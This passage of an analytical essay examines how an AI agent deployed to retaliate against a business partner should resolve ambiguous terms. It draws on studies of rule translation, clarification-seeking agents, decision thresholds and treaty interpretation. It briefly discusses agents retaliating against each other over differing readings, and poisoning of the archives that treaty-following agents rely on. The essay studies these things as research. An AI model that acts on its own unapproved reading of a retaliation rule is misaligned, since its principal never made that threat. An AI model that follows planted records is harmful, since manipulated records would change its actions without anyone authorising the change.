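| Rules after the researchers tidied names and structure | 17% | 39% |

These percentages exaggerate the disagreement about meaning. The comparison matched strings of text, so a coder who wrote "if A or B, then C" did not match one who wrote separate rules for A and B, although the two versions always give the same answer. The rise in shared terms is unsurprising, because the coders had just agreed on them. The more significant result is that coders with a common vocabulary still wrote mostly different rules. A solver like the one in VERIMED could show how many of those differences would ever change an outcome.

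Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) did look at outcomes in *Code-ifying the Law*. They had fifteen teams build a tool to tell people whether bankruptcy could cancel their debts under a short extract from a US statute. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The extract covers debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. Courts agree that each type needs separate consideration, and this was supposed to be the easy part of the statute to encode. Only two of the fifteen tools handled it correctly, one from each kind of team. Some stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support, so they never asked about student loans.

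The hard part was an exception for student loans that would cause "undue hardship". Six of the nine computer science teams left the ambiguity unresolved and asked users whether they faced undue hardship. All the law students saw that the phrase was ambiguous, but five of the six mixed teams still made the standard stricter than the one courts use, so that a computer could apply it. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, even though courts have cancelled loans for people above it. An engineer who needs a number for "seriously" might likewise use whatever threshold Alpha already has in a database.

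The participants were students and recent graduates who had at most five hours, so an experienced team might do much better. But the computer scientists' confidence is still a warning, because fifteen of the nineteen would have let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, while none of the law students would.

### A procedure that records each choice

One answer to these results is to make translators justify each choice in writing. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (Matei, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for doing this with health policies. The researchers wanted to turn two Japanese municipalities' rules on guidance for diabetics with kidney disease into programs that simulate who gets help. They had the language model GPT-5.1 generate 100 programs from each policy, then ran them all on the same imaginary patients.

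They measured the spread of results with normalized entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* / log₂ *K*, where *K* is the number of distinct results and *pᵢ* is the share of programs giving result *i*. The score is 1 when the results are evenly split and approaches 0 as the programs converge on one result. If the score was high, they took two programs with different common results, found the decision points that explained the difference, and traced these back to words in the policy. GPT-5.1 then repaired the text in four steps:

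1. Locate the ambiguous passage and leave the rest of the document alone.
2. Compare the competing readings with authoritative material, in this case a programme from Tokyo's metropolitan government. Choose a reading only if an explicit excerpt supports it.
3. Rewrite the passage with as few changes as possible, spelling out each "and", "or" and time limit.
4. Put the passage back and record the old words, the new words, the reason and the evidence.

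After the repair, more than 90% of new programs for the first municipality gave the same result, as did 70% of those for the second. Matei and colleagues stress that this consistency does not prove the programs correct, and their examples support this.

In the first municipality, the word "and" left it unclear whether patients had to meet two sets of criteria or only one. The repaired text resolves this, but it also changes the required score on a kidney-function test from between 30 and 60 to below 45, apparently to match the Tokyo programme. A diabetic with a score of 50 and no other sign of kidney damage meets the old criteria but not the new ones, while a similar patient with a score of 25 meets only the new ones. Matei and colleagues do not discuss this change. Comparing the new programs with each other could not reveal it, because they all came from the new text. A reader can see it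 at once by comparing the old and new passages, which is a good argument for keeping the record.

One repair in the second municipality was made to a passage that was already clear. The passage stated that people qualify under category A or category B, so a program that checked only category A was a mistranslation. When translations disagree, the translator therefore has to check whether the sentence allows both readings before rewriting it.

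Suppose Alpha's translator follows the four steps. A board decision on cutting off business partners defines a serious outage as at least 60 minutes, so the translator writes 60 and cites the decision. Alpha's contract with Beta makes each company responsible for attacks by its contractors, so the translator includes contractors and cites the clause. Alpha's documents do not specify how confident the agent must be about who caused an outage, and the procedure forbids unsupported assumptions, so the translator has to leave that threshold blank. Sending the blank to a person would require a fifth step. Whoever fills the blank decides whether the agent retaliates after a 90-minute outage when the agent is 80% confident about who caused it.

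The method also finds only ambiguities that change the results the researchers monitor on the inputs they simulate. If Alpha tests its rule on last year's incidents and none involved a contractor, nobody will see that the translations differ in how they treat contractors.

### Writing the code with a lawyer

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) argues for involving lawyers while the code is being written, because programmers otherwise spend hours on the phone asking them what the law means. A Catala file places each fragment of law next to the code that implements it, so that lawyers and programmers can work on it together.

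In the sessions Merigoux describes, the programmer proposes a rough translation of a short passage, and the lawyer tries to think of a situation that breaks one of its assumptions. If the programmer has assumed that each child belongs to one household, the lawyer asks about separated parents who share custody. They revise the code and try again. With Alpha's sentence, the programmer might record each outage as a start and end time. The lawyer would ask about twelve short outages, the programmer would add a running total, and the lawyer would then ask what period the total should cover.

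Escher and colleagues found that adding a lawyer to the team is not enough. Most of their mixed teams divided the work, with the law student writing an outline or flowchart for the computer scientist to implement. In half of these teams, the law student took no part in testing. The pair that succeeded worked much more like a Catala team. The law student read court decisions aloud, asked how the program's files worked, and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code. One successful pair is weak evidence, and Merigoux does not compare error rates with and without the Catala method. But the method is a plausible remedy for the failures Escher and colleagues observed, many of which occurred when one person handed work to another.

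### Contracts that software carries out

Courts have begun to consider what programmers' choices mean when software makes or performs a contract. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. A B2C2 director had designed the software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side caused such a shortage, and B2C2's software sold ether at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about.

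The programs followed fixed instructions and had no knowledge of their own, so the majority asked what the programmer had known or believed. They found that the programmer had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, and B2C2 won its contract claim. The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published advice in 2021 on smart legal contracts. These are binding contracts in which software automatically performs some or all of the obligations. The Commission would interpret a term in code as a reasonable person who understands code would. On that test, a rule that requires an outage of at least 30 minutes means 30 minutes, even if the translator intended 60.

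Alpha's threat is not an agreement with Beta, so these authorities apply to it only by analogy. They help establish what a rule means and whose knowledge matters once the code exists, but not whether the translator had the right to choose 30. The programmer in *Quoine* was a director of the company, whereas an engineer whom Alpha hires for a week is not. Grimmelmann's *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* compares programmers to lawyers and judges, since all of them interpret texts. But people obey a judge's interpretation because of the judge's office, and a translator holds no comparable one.

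### Technical choices and policy choices

Whoever chooses between 30 and 60 minutes decides when Alpha starts a conflict with Beta. Being the expert on clocks and network logs does not give the translator authority to make that decision. The choice can also be hard to notice. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, calls a similar effect of software design in US federal agencies "invisible policymaking". In France, researchers without access to the source code for housing benefit rebuilt the calculation and interviewed the law's drafters. *Rules, Computation and Politics* reports that they found three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed.

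Many choices are purely technical, and asking Alpha's executives about all of them would waste everyone's time. But someone has to decide which choices are technical. Merigoux distinguishes three kinds of ambiguity in legal texts. Syntactic ambiguities come from sentence structure, such as an unclear "and" or "or". Structural ambiguities arise between provisions, for example when two articles set different amounts for the same thing. Conceptual ambiguities come from terms that lawmakers often leave open on purpose. Merigoux considers the first two kinds relatively easy to fix, so those could be left to the translator.

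But an ambiguity that is easy to fix can still be important. The "and" in the Japanese policy determined which patients got help. An "or" in Alpha's condition would mean that losing card payments alone is enough to cut Beta off for a month.

Distinguishing cases give a better line. If no possible event would get opposite answers from two versions of a rule, the choice between them is technical and the translator can make it. If such an event exists, the translator can apply an answer that Alpha has already written down, but otherwise needs one from somebody with authority over the threat. For choices that Alpha's documents do not settle, the test works out like this:

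| Choice | An event that divides the versions | Who should choose |
|---|---|---|
| One rule with "or", or two separate rules | None | Translator |
| Exact times in seconds or in fractions of a minute | None | Translator |
| "At least 60 minutes" or "more than 60 minutes" | An outage of exactly 60 minutes | Alpha, or the translator with its permission |
| Checking the network every minute or every ten minutes | A nine-minute outage between checks | Alpha |
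| Card payments alone, or cards and transfers together | A failure of cards only | Alpha |
| 30 minutes or 60 minutes | A 40-minute outage | Alpha |

The third row shows that the test can be too strict. If the logs record fractions of a second, an outage of exactly 60 minutes will almost never happen, and Alpha can sensibly let the translator choose and leave a note. The choice matters more if the logs round to the nearest minute, because every outage between 59.5 and 60.5 minutes then counts as exactly 60.

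With checks every ten minutes, Beta could cause a series of nine-minute outages that the agent never detects, so the fourth row is more than the ordinary engineering choice it looks like. The translator is the person most likely to notice this and should explain it to Alpha.

The test has the same weakness as VERIMED's fixed vocabulary. If no variable can represent a choice about contractors, that choice will look technical. Alpha therefore needs to approve the list of variables as well as the thresholds, preferably in plain language and with examples of what each variable leaves out.

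Merigoux proposes a special court to rule on hypothetical cases from software teams before any real case arises. Its rulings would carry less weight than real judgments. A company could do something similar without a court. The translator would choose between readings that give the same result in every possible event, follow Alpha's documents where they settle an ambiguity, and turn the remaining ambiguities into a short list of hypothetical outages for someone at Alpha to rule on.

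## The case for asking the principal

Alpha can withdraw its threat against Beta, unlike the agent or the translator. This gives Alpha a claim to decide what the threat means, even though a language model may be better at predicting how ordinary readers understand "attack" and an engineer may know more about outages. If Alpha's chief executive says that contractors don't count as Beta, an agent that cuts Beta off over a contractor's actions is carrying out a threat that Alpha never made.

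### Who at Alpha can answer

Authentic interpretation is the legal term for a lawmaker's interpretation of its own law. Endicott (2020), in *Authentic Interpretation*, traces the idea from the Roman emperors Constantine and Justinian through Thomas Aquinas to Hobbes and Bentham. Most people have forgotten it because modern legal systems leave interpretation to independent courts, and Endicott thinks they have good general reasons to do so.

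The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) stated the principle more precisely in *Jaworzina Avis consultatif*, holding that the right to interpret a rule authoritatively belongs only to whoever has the power to change or abolish it. The case concerned the border between Poland and Czechoslovakia. In July 1920 the Conference of Ambassadors, acting for France, Britain, Italy and Japan, had divided the disputed district of Spisz between the two countries. Poland argued that this decision had left the border around Jaworzina open, and in November 1922 the Conference wrote a letter agreeing with Poland. The Court found that the Conference had lost the power to change its decision when it completed its task in 1920, so its letter did not settle the question.

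The agent should put its question to whoever can now amend or cancel the threat, even if someone else wrote it. If the executive who wrote Alpha's sentence has moved to another department, that executive can still give useful evidence about what it was meant to say, but should not decide the question. In a large company it may not be obvious who has the power to change the threat, so Alpha should name that person before it deploys the agent.

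Applying a ruling about a border to a company's threat is an inference. One reason to distrust lawmakers who interpret their own laws is that they can change a law while claiming to explain it, harming people who relied on the old version. Beta might have that complaint against Alpha, but the agent and the translator don't, because they have no stake of their own in the threat.

Alpha is also entitled to decide cases it never considered, such as the rented agent that repairs the network uninvited. It can make up its mind about them when asked.

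### Asking a question in words

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, built a system that questions the user before it writes a formula. The formulas are in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time, such as "whenever the car goes faster than 45 metres per second, the engine speed must drop below 2,700 rpm within four seconds". The system works as follows:

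1. A small language model, trained for the purpose, checks whether the requirement lacks a time limit, a number or a logical connection. If so, a larger model asks the user for it and adds the answer to the text. This repeats until nothing seems to be missing.
2. A second detector checks whether the wording still has more than one meaning. If it does, a model translates the requirement into a formula several times, as in VERIMED.
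3. A model translates each formula back into English. It always uses the same phrase for the same symbol, so that differences between the English versions reflect differences between the formulas.
4. A model compares these versions with the original requirement, reports where they diverge, and writes a question about the divergence.
5. The user answers, a model rewrites the requirement, and the second detector checks it again. When it finds no more ambiguity, another model writes the final formula.

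For Alpha's sentence, step 1 would probably produce a question about how long an outage has to last. Step 4 would produce a question about contractors only if some of the sampled formulas included them and others did not.

Answering the questions does not guarantee the right formula. In the main example that Fang and colleagues give, a user writes that between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal *x*₁ exceeds 0.2, signal *x*₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much *x*₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time *x*₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is:

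F[10,150](*x*₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](*x*₂ < 0.5)

F means "at some moment in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval". The formula gets both of the user's answers wrong. Its 30 seconds start at time zero, so if *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula restricts *x*₂ from 0 to 30 seconds instead of from 100 to 130. It also replaces a decrease of 0.5 with a value below 0.5. The user can check each rewritten sentence, but the system then writes the formula without asking the user to check it. A similar mistake in Alpha's rule would count Beta's 30-day penalty from the day Alpha switched the agent on.

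Most of the system's formulas were better than this one. On requirements with known defects, human judges accepted 91.5% to 98.4% of them, depending on the dataset and the type of defect. Claude 4 Sonnet, which asked its own questions without the trained detectors, scored 61% to 82%.

However, the people who answered the questions in Fang and colleagues' study were stand-ins, ten graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of signal temporal logic. Three of them answered for each defective requirement. When two people clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched 87.2% of the time. Translation errors may explain some of the mismatches, but the rest suggest that even experts make different assumptions about what somebody else wanted, which is a reason to ask the person whose requirement it is.

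Badly chosen questions can also do harm. Fang and colleagues tested five general-purpose models with and without the chance to ask questions. When they could ask, all five produced formulas closer to the reference answers on one dataset but did slightly worse on the other, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 56.8% to 53.7%. The paper's conclusion that interactive methods do better therefore holds for only one of the two datasets. The models correctly judged whether a requirement was ambiguous only 43% to 59% of the time, so many of their questions were probably unnecessary or missed the real problem. Newer models may be better at this.

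### Asking about a case

The alternative is to describe an event and ask Alpha whether it would want to retaliate. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) shows how to find suitable events when the candidate rules are formulas about sequences of steps. Given two formulas, the method goes through sequences up to a certain length, shortest first, until it finds one on which they disagree. The user's answer about that sequence rules out one of the formulas.

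If no short sequence distinguishes the formulas, the method can turn each one into an automaton, a machine that reads a sequence step by step and then accepts or rejects it. It then combines the two automata into a third that accepts exactly the sequences on which the formulas disagree. If the third automaton accepts nothing, the formulas are equivalent and there is nothing to ask. The method can also exclude impossible sequences, such as an outage that ends before it begins, so that Alpha is not asked about them.

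A case like this would have exposed the errors in the ClarifySTL example. Suppose *x*₂ stays at 0.9 until *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, and *x*₂ then drops to 0.4 for the next 30 seconds. This is what the user asked for, but the formula rejects it because *x*₂ was above 0.5 during the first 30 seconds. The user could notice that something was wrong without understanding any logic.

Cases are a slow way to find a number, though. If Alpha's threshold is one of the 32 whole minutes from 30 to 61, finding it takes five yes-or-no cases, each of which halves the range. Asking "how many minutes?" takes one question. An open question can also reveal a reading that none of the candidate formulas contains, which a choice between a 30-minute rule and a 60-minute rule would not. For example, Alpha might reply that it doesn't care about minutes and only wants to retaliate if customers lose money.

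The two methods therefore work best together. The translator can first ask Alpha in words, then write the rule, and then present cases to Alpha to check that the rule does what Alpha said. Each case should test only one clause, so that if Alpha answers "no", the translator knows which clause caused it.

### Why approving the formula is not enough

Alpha could save time by reading the finished rule and signing it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a rule in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans. The participant had to judge whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win the game for blue. There were three possible answers:

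- the rule is valid;
- no plan can satisfy the rule;
- some plans satisfy the rule but let blue lose.

Participants practised first, with feedback, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer on top of a $5 fee.

On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the rules in the full set of cases were valid, so somebody who approved every rule without reading it would have got about 50% right. Participants were usually right about valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

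Plain English did not solve the problem. Some participants saw the rule sometimes as a formula and sometimes as a decision tree or indented English text. They preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly associated with higher scores.

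The game was unfamiliar, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that the same error rates apply to real systems. An executive reading one rule about a real business partner might take more care. But Alpha's executive would also be looking for events that the rule handles wrongly, and would be similarly tempted to imagine one obvious attack, see that the rule covers it, and sign.

Judging a single event seems to be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula, and they did better. The comparison isn't clean, because these people had training in temporal logic and only two answers to choose from. But Alpha's task would be simpler than theirs, since it can judge an event without reading a formula. Siu and colleagues recommend letting users choose between several rules and showing example runs next to a rule,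 although they did not test either idea.

### When a question is worth its cost

Some commercial software already flags ambiguity so that the user can resolve it. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate text into logic and compare it with a company's rules. If confidence in the translation falls below a threshold the company sets, the checks return "translation ambiguous" instead of a verdict, and Amazon advises asking the user for clarification. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be.

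Suppose the contractor's 40-minute outage has just happened. Let *p* be the probability that Alpha meant R1, the broad reading under which the agent should retaliate. For illustration, suppose a false retaliation carries a loss of 100, a missed retaliation a loss of 30, and asking a loss of 5, which includes the manager's time and the delay. The expected loss is then 30*p* from holding back and 100(1 − *p*) from retaliating.

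| *p* | Hold back | Retaliate | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 90 | 5 | Hold back |
| 0.60 | 18 | 40 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.77 | 23 | 23 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 29 | 3 | 5 | Retaliate |

At *p* = 0.6, an agent that can't ask should hold back, with an expected loss of 18. Asking reduces the loss by 13, to 5. Asking is worthwhile when this loss of 5 is smaller than the expected losses from both holding back, 30*p*, and retaliating, 100(1 − *p*). This is true when *p* is between about 0.17 and 0.95. Asking helps most when *p* is about 0.77, where holding back and retaliating have the same expected loss of about 23. If the loss from asking were greater than that, asking would never be worthwhile.

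With these numbers, the agent should be at least 95% sure of R1 before it retaliates without asking, but only 83% sure of R2 before it holds back without asking. The thresholds differ because a false retaliation is worse than a missed one.

The calculation also assumes that Alpha's answer is always right. Suppose Alpha misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever reading it meant. At *p* = 0.6, asking and then following the answer costs 5 + *e*(0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100), or 5 + 58*e*. Asking is then better than holding back only if *e* is below about 22%. If Alpha's manager understood formulas no better than the people in the capture-the-flag experiment, asking the manager to approve one could easily be worse than not asking. A clear question about one event is much more likely to keep *e* below that limit.

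The hardest number to estimate is *p*. An agent might translate Alpha's sentence many times and count how often R1 comes up, but this measures how the model tends to translate the sentence, not what Alpha meant. If the model always chooses R1, the agent will estimate *p* at 1 and never ask. An agent should therefore be wary of an estimate near 0 or 1 unless something Alpha wrote supports it. The calculation also understates the value of asking, because Alpha's answer will settle every later event of the same kind.

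### What agents do when they can ask

Several teams have tested whether AI agents ask questions when their instructions are incomplete. None of the tasks involved threats, and language models played the users who answered.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted important information from office, programming and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the original tool-use tasks and 47% of the incomplete ones in at least one of three attempts. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it completed 78% of the incomplete ones. Asking therefore recovered a little over half of the loss, even though the simulated user knew exactly what was missing.

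Much of the remaining loss may come from poor questions. In a review by another model, the most common fault was combining several questions in one. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on all three sets of tasks but gained the least or nearly the least per question on two of them.

Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", instead of deleting it. Agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about the vague phrases, whereas they noticed missing details more easily. "Seriously" in Alpha's sentence is also vague, so an agent might ask Alpha about a missing penalty but not about what "seriously" means.

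When an agent asks also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran more than 6,000 trials in which they supplied the missing information at a chosen point in the task, whether or not the agent had asked for it. On the tool-use tasks, the timing made a large difference when the missing information was the goal:

| When the agent learned the goal | Success rate |
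|---|---|
| At the start | 80% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% |
| After 30% | 50% |
| After 50% | 44% |
| After 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

This steep fall did not appear on programming tasks, where agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a task succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On the office tasks, agents succeeded so rarely that timing hardly mattered.

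Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If the agent has committed to a fraction *C* of its work, clarification can then be worth at most 1 − *C* of what it was worth at the start. An agent writing a report commits gradually, but Alpha's agent may spend months only watching a network, with *C* close to zero, and then commit almost completely when it cuts Beta off. If the model carries over to retaliation, the time to ask is before the first act that Alpha can't undo, however late that comes. Waiting may still allow more harm if the attack is continuing.

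Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 was on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 50% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task had some information missing.

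These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in general. Pu and colleagues gave the same three models incomplete tasks from the same office benchmark, again with a tool for asking, and found rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 11% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Alpha can't assume that its own agent will ask just because the model behind it asked in somebody else's test. Alpha can instead have the rule require a query whenever the candidate readings give different results for an event and no earlier answer covers it. The program then sends Alpha the query without leaving that decision to the model.

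### Fatigue, deliberate vagueness and answers in a crisis

People who get too many questions stop reading them carefully. An executive who has approved nine trivial queries may approve the tenth without noticing that it starts a conflict. Telling the agent to ask less reduces the number of questions, but it can also reduce the benefit of asking. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, and in another that the user was a very busy executive. Over 300 trials, its questions fell from 266 to 124, and the improvement it got from asking fell by about a third. The model was somewhat selective about which questions to drop, since it still asked more often when the missing information was essential.

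A better remedy is to ask Alpha only about ambiguities that change the outcome and that its documents don't settle. The agent needs to ask about each one only once, as long as it keeps the answer. The list could then be short enough for Alpha to go through in a single meeting.

Another objection is that Alpha may have chosen the word "seriously" because it was vague. Perhaps Alpha wants to keep its options open, or perhaps its executives could not agree on a number and compromised on "seriously". That is a good reason to keep the vague sentence in Alpha's own policy, but a weak reason not to ask Alpha what it means. When a 40-minute outage happens, the agent will have to either retaliate or not, and the agent or the translator will make that choice if Alpha doesn't.

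Alpha can keep its discretion by answering "ask me when it happens" for outages between 30 and 60 minutes, or it can leave the choice to the agent. Both are valid answers, though they leave the wording as vague as it was. If the executives disagree, asking will at least reveal the disagreement while there is still time to resolve it, although some of them won't welcome this.

The most serious worry is that Alpha will answer differently in a crisis. A manager who would say when calm that contractors don't count may say that they do when the payment network is down and customers are complaining. The judges in *Jaworzina Avis consultatif* faced a similar change of mind by the Conference. Apart from the question of who had authority, they refused to treat the Conference's letter as decisive because it came more than two years after the decision and contradicted what the Conference had said at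 the time. They gave more weight to a treaty that the same people signed within two weeks of the decision and to the maps attached to the decision.

Unlike the Conference, Alpha can still change its rule. If Alpha said in March that contractors don't count but says during an outage in June that they do, the agent should treat the June answer as an amendment, not as an explanation of what the threat had meant all along. The agent can show the manager the March answer and require whatever approval Alpha demands for a change of policy. There is also good reason to apply the amendment only to later events. Punishment can't have deterred Beta from an act the threat didn't cover at the time, and it makes good behaviour look less safe.

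An answer given in a crisis is sometimes better than one given in advance, because Alpha may know things in June that it could not have known in March, such as that the contractor had been trying to stop a fire from spreading through a data centre. Alpha can always decide not to carry out its threat, although its credibility may suffer. Holding the agent back doesn't need the same safeguards as widening the threat. One manager could have the power to do the first, while the second could require two people.

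### Asking before deployment

Most of these difficulties are smaller if the translator asks the principal before Alpha deploys the agent. Nobody is angry yet, a week's delay does little harm, and one person can answer all the questions together and notice when two answers conflict. The answers also provide the kind of early evidence that the judges in the *Jaworzina* case preferred.

Asking in advance wastes effort on events that never happen. Suppose a question causes a loss of 5 in a calm meeting and 15 in a crisis, when somebody has to wake the chief executive and Beta's attack may be continuing. Let *q* be the chance that the event occurs. Waiting causes an average loss of 15*q*, so asking in advance causes a smaller loss if *q* is above one third. At *p* = 0.6, a crisis question is still worth asking, because holding back without an answer causes a loss of 18. Alpha should therefore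 settle the likely cases first, such as medium-length outages and contractors, and leave the strange ones until they come up. If Alpha might be out of reach during a crisis, it makes sense to ask about less likely cases too.

A latent ambiguity, such as the one that arises if Beta splits into two companies, can't appear on any list made before deployment. But the agent can still ask about it before an attack. The split will probably be public months before either company does anything to Alpha's network, so Alpha can have the agent watch for such changes and send a query the day it learns of one.

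## The case for agreeing the reading with the counterparty

A threat can deter Beta from an act only if Beta knows that Alpha would punish that act. Suppose Alpha's chief executive rules that contractors count as part of Beta, but nobody at Beta thinks of them that way, so Beta has no reason to supervise them more closely. If a contractor causes an outage and Alpha's agent cuts Beta off, the agent has applied the threat as Alpha intended, but the threat did nothing to prevent the outage.

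Alpha could announce its reading, but Beta might reject it, and Beta may have its own agent with instructions to block Alpha's payments if Alpha cuts Beta off without provocation. Suppose Alpha follows R1 and Beta thinks R2 is right. After the contractor's 40-minute outage, R1 requires Alpha's agent to cut Beta off. Under R2 there was no attack, so Beta's agent treats the cut-off as unprovoked and blocks Alpha's payments, which Alpha's agent records as a second attack. Each company's log now shows the other attacking first, although neither agent has malfunctioned.

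AI agents have punished each other over this kind of disagreement in a simple game. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) had a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. The players had to step on some coins together to take them, and these coins gave one player a larger reward than the other. The rest needed only one player. Taking only the shared coins produces the largest total reward, but if the players also care about equality, the worse-off player should sometimes take a coin alone. Agents trained separately on these two standards classified some of each other's moves as defection and punished them, even when the moves followed a reasonable standard.

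### One-sided threats and shared agreements

Alpha doesn't need Beta's consent to make a threat, withdraw it or decide what it means. It may want to consult Beta anyway, because Beta will find it easier to obey a condition it understands and accepts. But Alpha can end the talks whenever it likes and keep its own reading.

The condition may instead be a clause in a contract, such as "Either company may suspend the connection for 30 days after a serious attack by the other." Alpha and Beta can change this clause only together, so by the reasoning in the *Jaworzina* case neither chief executive can settle its meaning alone. The clause also applies to both companies, which gives each a reason to interpret it moderately. If Alpha insists that attacks by contractors count, Beta could suspend the connection after an attack by one of Alpha's contractors.

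### What treaty law says about later agreements

Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means (Article 31(3)(a)), and they give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one (Article 31(4)). By analogy, Alpha and Beta could define a "serious attack" in the contract as an outage of at least 45 minutes, or agree on that definition in a signed note a year later.

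The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) sets out conclusions by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, on how such later agreements work. An agreement about meaning can narrow or widen the range of possible readings. It need not be legally binding, but the parties must know about the shared understanding and accept it. Clearer and more specific agreements carry more weight. Under the conclusions, parties who agree on a meaning are presumed to intend to interpret their treaty, not to amend it.

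A party can sometimes accept another's practice by staying silent, if the circumstances call for a reaction. But Alpha should be careful about relying on Beta's silence. If Alpha's agent cuts Beta off over a contractor's actions and Beta doesn't protest, Beta may have accepted that contractors count, or it may have assumed that its own staff were to blame. A signed note on whether contractors count would remove the doubt.

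These rules govern treaties between states, and contract law can differ. English courts, for example, generally don't use the parties' later conduct to interpret a written contract. Alpha and Beta can avoid this problem by stating in the contract how they will record an agreed reading.

### Agents that follow a shared text

Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that states deploy agents that obey their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Two states could use such a treaty to limit when their agents may retaliate, though the proposal covers treaties in general and nobody has tested it on threats. The agent would interpret the treaty much as a lawyer would:

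1. It reads the disputed words in their ordinary meaning, together with the rest of the treaty and its stated purpose.
2. It looks up later agreements between the parties and checks how they have applied the treaty.
3. It considers other rules of international law that apply between them.
4. If the meaning is still ambiguous or the result is absurd, it consults the negotiating records.

The agent needs an up-to-date archive for the second step, and anyone who plants false records in it can change what the agent does. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. They suggest that agents could rely only on authenticated records. This would be easy for Alpha and Beta, who need little more than one folder of documents they have both signed.

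A treaty could also direct each agent to follow the practice of other treaty-following agents, so that their readings converge. But the agents might then settle a question that no government had considered. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, practice establishes an agreement only if the parties know about the shared understanding and accept it. States could write a different rule into their treaty, but that would amount to letting the agents choose the reading.

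Even agents with the same text and archive may disagree. A neutral judge looks for the best reading, while a government's lawyer often looks for a defensible one that favours the government. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests when several readings are defensible. They suggest that the parties might tolerate minor differences in how their agents apply a treaty. That tolerance is dangerous for retaliation conditions, because the difference between R1 and R2, both defensible readings, was enough to start the feud between Alpha's and Beta's agents.

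Alpha and Beta could test for this bias by swapping the companies' names in a case. If Alpha's agent counts Beta's contractors as part of Beta but not Alpha's contractors as part of Alpha, it is favouring its own side.

Maas and Olasunkanmi also propose a tribunal with authority to interpret the treaty. It would rule on real incidents and hypothetical cases, and the agents would follow its rulings and perhaps learn to extrapolate from them. Merigoux's special court would do something similar for software teams, but the treaty tribunal would bind both sides of a dispute. Its rulings might drift from what the states want, and the states might then leave the treaty. Alpha and Beta could reduce this risk by letting either company ask for a ruling and letting the two together overrule the tribunal.

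### How the United States and the Soviet Union discussed ambiguities

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. They also set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission met in private at least twice a year.

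The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains testimony from two US commissioners and a State Department account of the disputes. Five of them show how the process worked:

| Dispute | What was unclear | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos, 1973 | Whether they would hold missiles | The US concluded that they were launch-control centres and closed the matter in 1977 |
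| Soviet air-defence radar, 1973–74 | Whether tracking missiles was testing "in an ABM mode" | The Soviets denied it, but the activity soon stopped |
| Soviet radar in Kamchatka, 1975 | Whether the site was already a test range in 1972 | Both sides accepted that it was, and clarified how to establish new ranges |
| US shelters over missile silos | Whether protection from the weather was "deliberate concealment" | The US shrank the shelters in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
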